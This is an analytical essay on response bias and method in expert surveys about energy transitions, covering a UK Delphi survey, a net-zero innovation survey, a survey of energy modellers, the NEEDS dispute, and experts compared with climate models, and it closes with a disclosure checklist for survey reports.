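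*Transitions, disruptions and revolutions* (Winskel and Kattirtzi, 2020) reports a Delphi survey on whether the UK is heading for a "smart and local energy revolution", in which local, digitally controlled systems would replace the national one. *Expert perceptions of game-changing innovations towards net zero* (Perdana, Xexakis and colleagues, 2022) reports how climate and energy experts rated 27 innovations, from nuclear fusion to car sharing. *Rarely pure and never simple* (Bock and Pfenninger-Lee, 2025) covers a survey of people who build or use energy models, who were asked how objective they think the models are. The fourth survey was part of NEEDS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2004 to 2009 and ranked electricity technologies for 2050. The figures for NEEDS come from *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores*, by two of the project's critics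 (Mearns and Sornette, 2021).

| | UK Delphi | Innovation survey | Modelling survey | NEEDS (critics' account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | Four-point likelihood scale with "cannot say"; agreement with policy actions | Five verbal ratings with "not able to respond" | Agree–disagree, five points | Web questionnaire with 36 criteria |
| Sample | 113 researchers and stakeholders | 260 experts from 56 countries | 166 modellers and model users | 159 stakeholders |
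| Response rate | 22% | About 9% | Unknown (open call) | 5.6% |
| Order | No randomisation reported | Technologies first, then social and business innovations | No randomisation reported | Not described |
| Anonymity | Comments published with job descriptions | Not described | Anonymised data | Not described |
| Reported checks | Second round; comparisons by discipline, expertise and type of employer | Comparisons by occupation, region and gender | Pretest with seven colleagues; opposite statements | Earlier survey about the criteria |

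The job descriptions in the UK report, such as "senior academic mathematician" and "chair of an environmental NGO", may let colleagues guess who wrote a comment. Respondents who foresaw this may have been less candid, but there is no way to tell from the survey.

### Agreement in the UK Delphi

The UK respondents rated the likelihood of three ways the country might govern its energy system in 2040. Seventy-seven per cent considered it likely or highly likely that national and local bodies would share powers more widely, 35 per cent that arrangements would stay much as they are, and 30 per cent that regional priorities would come before national strategy. Winskel and Kattirtzi conclude that most experts expect a moderate shift towards local control.

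The three figures add up to 142 per cent. If the futures were strict alternatives and "likely" meant a chance of more than half, nobody could consistently call more than one of them likely, and the total could not exceed 100. At least 21 per cent of the respondents must have called two or all three likely. Acquiescence could explain this, but so could the wording, because two of the futures leave national bodies in charge of strategy and an expert could reasonably expect something that fits both descriptions. Taking the excess off all three figures equally leaves 63, 21 and 16 per cent. The order stays the same and the leading future keeps its majority, but it no longer meets a 70 per cent threshold.

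The policy questions are more exposed to response bias. More than 90 per cent of both academics and non-academics agreed with measures to digitalise energy systems, and more than 85 per cent of both groups agreed with using competitive markets to promote low-carbon technologies. None of the proposed actions quoted in the article mentions a cost, and the survey apparently included no opposite statements to reveal automatic agreement.

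The mix of respondents affected the results too. Among those who described themselves as experts on energy security and flexibility, 59 per cent supported speeding up the move to distributed generation and storage, compared with 93 per cent of other respondents. These experts made up 27 per cent of the sample, so overall support was about 84 per cent. A panel of only these experts would have missed a 70 per cent threshold that the full panel passed.

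Winskel and Kattirtzi also looked for camps among their respondents by scoring each answer from +2 for a highly disruptive view to −2 for one that favours continuity. Four of the five propositions about governance and local balancing describe a move towards local systems. Someone who called all five likely would score +5, and someone who called them all unlikely would score −5, whatever they believed. Across the whole survey, 19 per cent of respondents leaned towards disruption and 3 per cent towards continuity. Automatic agreement may have contributed to this imbalance, and a balanced set of propositions would have shown whether it did.

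Conformity, by contrast, cannot have had much effect. Respondents both changed their view and explicitly referred to other people's answers in only 1 per cent of second-round responses, and the article reports mostly first-round results.

### Opinions or a habit of agreeing?

Bock and Pfenninger-Lee showed every respondent 18 statements, made up of nine pairs of opposites. They defined consensus on a statement as at least 70 per cent of respondents agreeing with it or at least 70 per cent disagreeing, and found it on seven statements.

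In one pair of statements, the first was that analyses should be easy to interpret without knowing the model, and the second was that readers cannot interpret scenarios properly without such information. Just over half of respondents (50.3 per cent) agreed with both or disagreed with both. Fifty-five per cent agreed with the first and at least 70 per cent with the second, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both. The statements are compatible, so this may not be acquiescence, although it looks like it. A modeller may think that analyses ought to be understandable on their own and also that they currently aren't.

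The second such pair asked whether modellers should recommend precise actions or only set out the pros and cons, and 39.0 per cent of respondents gave the same answer to both statements. Here too, a respondent might want both, such as a list of options with a recommendation for each policy goal. Automatic agreement could explain only the answers of those who agreed with both statements, so it would help to publish their share separately from the share who disagreed with both.

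The study's main finding is more vulnerable to respondents' habit of agreeing with statements. The researchers used eight statements to sort respondents into a "positivist" group, who believe that models can reach objective truth, and a more sceptical "postpositivist" group. Agreeing with any of the eight counted as positivist, so a person who agrees with everything would look like a positivist. The positivist group scored higher on all eight, including the statement that one should rely on renowned modellers without question, but either real beliefs or a habit of agreeing would produce that result.

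Answers to the opposite statements could separate the two explanations, which matters most when comparing regions. Respondents living in Africa made up 46 per cent of the positivist group, and 62.5 per cent of respondents in Africa agreed that the same modelling tools give precise results in diverse contexts, compared with 30 per cent of those in Europe. Answers to all eight positivist statements varied by region, but answers to only ten of the 18 statements overall varied significantly, which suggests that few of the statements worded the other way did. A regional difference in the habit of agreeing would produce this pattern, but so might differences in training or experience, since over half of the respondents with two years of experience or less came from Africa.

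The difference between men and women is harder to attribute to acquiescence, because it appeared on statements worded in both directions. Bock and Pfenninger-Lee recommend more diverse modelling teams and training that covers more than technique. Both may be good ideas, but until someone analyses the oppositely worded statements by region, the survey is weak evidence that modellers in Africa need such training more than modellers elsewhere.

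### From verbal ratings to priorities

The innovation survey led to firmer advice. Perdana and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-evaluate scenarios that rely heavily on carbon capture and storage, because experts see a high risk of delay. They also advise giving less weight to nuclear fusion and to capturing carbon dioxide from the air in scenarios that aim for net zero around 2050.

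The questionnaire had 102 questions and a suggested duration of 15 minutes, or about nine seconds per question. Respondents rated each innovation's potential to reduce emissions, when it would become available and how likely it was to be delayed. They could record an existing opinion in that time but not form a new one, which made satisficing a risk. Only 48 per cent of respondents answered every question about the 14 technologies, compared with 84 per cent for the 13 social and business innovations.

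The researchers converted the verbal ratings of potential into numbers, from 0 for "very low" to 4 for "very high", which treats every step on the scale as equally large. Suppose half of the experts rate one innovation's potential "very high" and half rate it "moderate", while all of them rate a second innovation's potential "high". Both innovations average 3. If the experts take "moderate" to mean saving 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, "high" 200 million and "very high" 600 million, their estimates average 350 million tonnes for the first innovation and 200 million for the second.

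For the ranking, the team removed people who had answered "not able to respond" for more than half of the innovations, then replaced each remaining "not able to respond" with the average of the other answers. It also gave less weight to respondents with many such answers. Replacing missing answers with the average leaves the average unchanged but makes the experts seem to agree more than they did. For the potential of iron ore electrolysis, a low-carbon way to make iron, 25 per cent of respondents could not answer. Replacing a quarter of the answers with the average reduces their standard deviation by 13 per cent.

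Two further problems could have shifted the averages. Some items bundled several technologies, such as power-to-gas, flywheels and new batteries under "next-generation energy storage", and respondents may have rated the whole bundle by its most promising member. The questionnaire also showed a net-zero scenario from the International Energy Agency that may have understated the need for carbon removal. Perdana and colleagues acknowledge both problems but expect the second effect to be small, since most respondents rated bioenergy with carbon capture as having moderate to high potential. However, those ratings might have been even higher without the scenario. They could have measured the effect by hiding the scenario from a random half of the respondents.

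Rankings were similar across occupations, regions and genders, so the large share of European academics is less likely to have determined the result. However, a bias common to all the groups would not show up in this comparison. The broad ordering is still probably sound, because only a very large bias could reverse the order of alternative building materials, which scored 2.78, and nuclear fusion, which scored 1.05. The order of the top three is much less certain, because hydrogen in steelmaking (2.72) and energy storage (2.70) scored almost as high as alternative building materials.

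### The dispute over NEEDS

NEEDS evaluated 26 technologies by their total cost, including damage to health and the environment, and by a multi-criteria analysis based on what stakeholders considered important. Mearns and Sornette write that, among the seven technologies that also appear in their own study, nuclear power came first on cost but sixth in the multi-criteria analysis, where solar technologies did best. They accuse the project of designing a questionnaire that would produce this outcome.

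Hirschberg, of the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, rejected that inference in a reply that they quote. The cost method hardly covers the social side of sustainability, and it weights a euro of direct cost and a euro of damage equally. The multi-criteria method was meant to include social concerns and to let people weight the criteria differently. Hirschberg said it was clear from the start that the results would differ. This is a good answer to the claim that the reversal itself proves bias, since methods that measure different things can disagree without either being faulty, but it does not settle whether the criteria and the sample were fair.

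The critics' complaint about the sample has some force, because only 159 of the 2,848 people invited took part. They add that 61.5 per cent of participants were academics, but that figure describes the 275 people who answered an earlier survey about the choice of criteria. Neither figure shows bias, which would require evidence that the people who did not take part would have weighted the criteria differently.

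They also object that respondents faced 936 "near impossible" questions, one for each combination of 36 criteria and 26 technologies. Hirschberg's reply suggests that respondents instead expressed preferences between criteria. If the project calculated how each technology performed, respondents only had to weight the 36 criteria. This would still be difficult. For example, one criterion measured the use of scarce metals in kilograms of antimony equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and few people can say how much that matters to them without knowing how much the technologies differ.

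Their strongest objection is that some criteria overlap. The questionnaire listed uranium use, land contaminated by radioactive isotopes and radioactive waste separately, and all three count mainly against nuclear power. As in the example with two kinds of cost, splitting a concern into several criteria can increase its weight. But a criterion can be fair even if only one technology does badly on it, and radioactive waste is a real disadvantage that wind farms don't have. A fair test would merge the overlapping criteria, use a weight that people had chosen for the merged criterion as a whole, and check whether the ranking changed.

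The critics' alternative has similar weaknesses. Mearns and Sornette invited readers of Mearns's energy blog to score 13 technologies on 12 criteria in the public comments. Nineteen people scored most of them, and nuclear power, gas and hydropower scored highest. The participants were self-selected and could see one another's scores, which exposed them to anchoring and conformity. The average scores settled after about five people answered, which the critics take as a sign that the group was large enough. It could also mean that later participants followed earlier ones. The critics concede that a different group might produce quite different scores.

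Their 12 criteria overlap as well. Scores for costs to the grid and benefits to the grid were almost perfectly correlated, so the total counts nearly the same judgement twice. They defend this by arguing that engineering benefits differ from financial costs. The scores for cost did closely match published estimates, so at least some judgements had a sound basis.

Weighting the criteria by importance barely changed the blog readers' ranking, because nuclear power scored well on every criterion. An option that leads on nearly every criterion ranks first under almost any weights. In such a case, biased weights have little effect on the ranking, and any distortion comes mostly from biased scores, for example from a halo effect.

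### Experts and models on the way to 2 °C

Researchers can also compare survey answers directly with model results. In *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2°C scenarios*, van Sluisveld, Harmsen and colleagues compared the projections of 39 technology experts with those of seven integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. They contacted 117 experts, and a third of them answered between 2014 and 2016. Between 6 and 12 experts gave estimates for each technology, and no expert covered more than one.

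Assuming no new climate policy, the typical solar expert expected about six times as much solar capacity in 2030 as the typical model projected, and about twenty times as much in 2050. In scenarios that limited warming to 2 °C, the experts still expected far more solar power than the models projected, while the models included more carbon capture and storage. The experts' ranking of wind power broadly matched the models' results.

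The results for nuclear power depended on whom the researchers asked. When all 39 experts ranked the technologies by their share of electricity in 2050, they placed nuclear power lower than the models did. The six nuclear specialists' estimates of that share did not differ significantly from the models', but with so few specialists, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

The survey included several precautions against bias. Experts gave low, middle and high estimates before seeing any model results, which could have anchored their answers. They also estimated both capacity and share of electricity, which should be consistent with each other. In the 2 °C scenario, experts and models roughly agreed on wind capacity for 2030, but the experts expected wind to supply a larger share of electricity. They may have assumed more output per turbine or lower total electricity demand,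 and a question about either assumption would have shown which.

Self-interest cannot explain all the differences between the experts' estimates and the model results. Solar specialists may have overstated their technology's prospects to promote it, or because they hoped it would succeed (desirability bias). But carbon capture specialists' estimates for their own technology were lower than the model results. If they too were inclined to promote their field, the gap between what they privately expected and the model results was even wider.

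Van Sluisveld and colleagues give reasons why either the models or the experts could be wrong, so neither should simply be used to correct the other. The models rely on long historical records, and years can pass between updates, so they may miss a technology that has recently started growing quickly. Later modelling included more renewable power, though still less than the experts expected. The experts may have projected a few exceptional years of growth too far ahead, or underestimated how hard it is to run a grid on variable sources.

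The models and the experts could both be right, because a technology can be part of the cheapest solution and still be unlikely to get built. The models calculated a cheap way to meet the target, assuming that every country introduced the same carbon tax immediately. The experts could consider politics, public opposition and the lack of large carbon capture projects.

The 2 °C projections apply only if the world follows a path towards that target, and the others only if there is no new climate policy. If countries do something in between, actual solar capacity in 2050 will not directly test either set of projections.

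Modellers can learn more by putting the experts' solar share into a model and seeing what else has to change. If total costs barely rise, carbon capture had only a small cost advantage in the original result, and policy advice should not rely heavily on that result. If the model needs an implausible amount of storage, the modellers can ask the experts how they would solve that problem.

### What a survey report should disclose

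Readers can judge these risks only if the report gives them enough detail. Even a response rate is hard to check without the underlying counts. The UK survey reports 22 per cent, for example, but 127 replies to the 614 invitations it lists would be 21. A report should include:

- the full questionnaire, with any background material, the order of the questions and whether the order was random
- how the team found its respondents, and how many people it invited, how many replied and how many answered each question
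- whether people answered for themselves or their organisation, who paid for the survey, what the team promised about anonymity and what stage the policy had reached
- the full distribution of answers, including "don't know", and what the team did with missing answers
- any threshold for consensus, when the team chose it, and the results from each round
- the low, middle and high estimates behind any cost range
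- the criteria and weights behind any ranking, and the weights at which the leading options change places
- every check for bias, with its result and margin of error, and the likely biases that the team did not check
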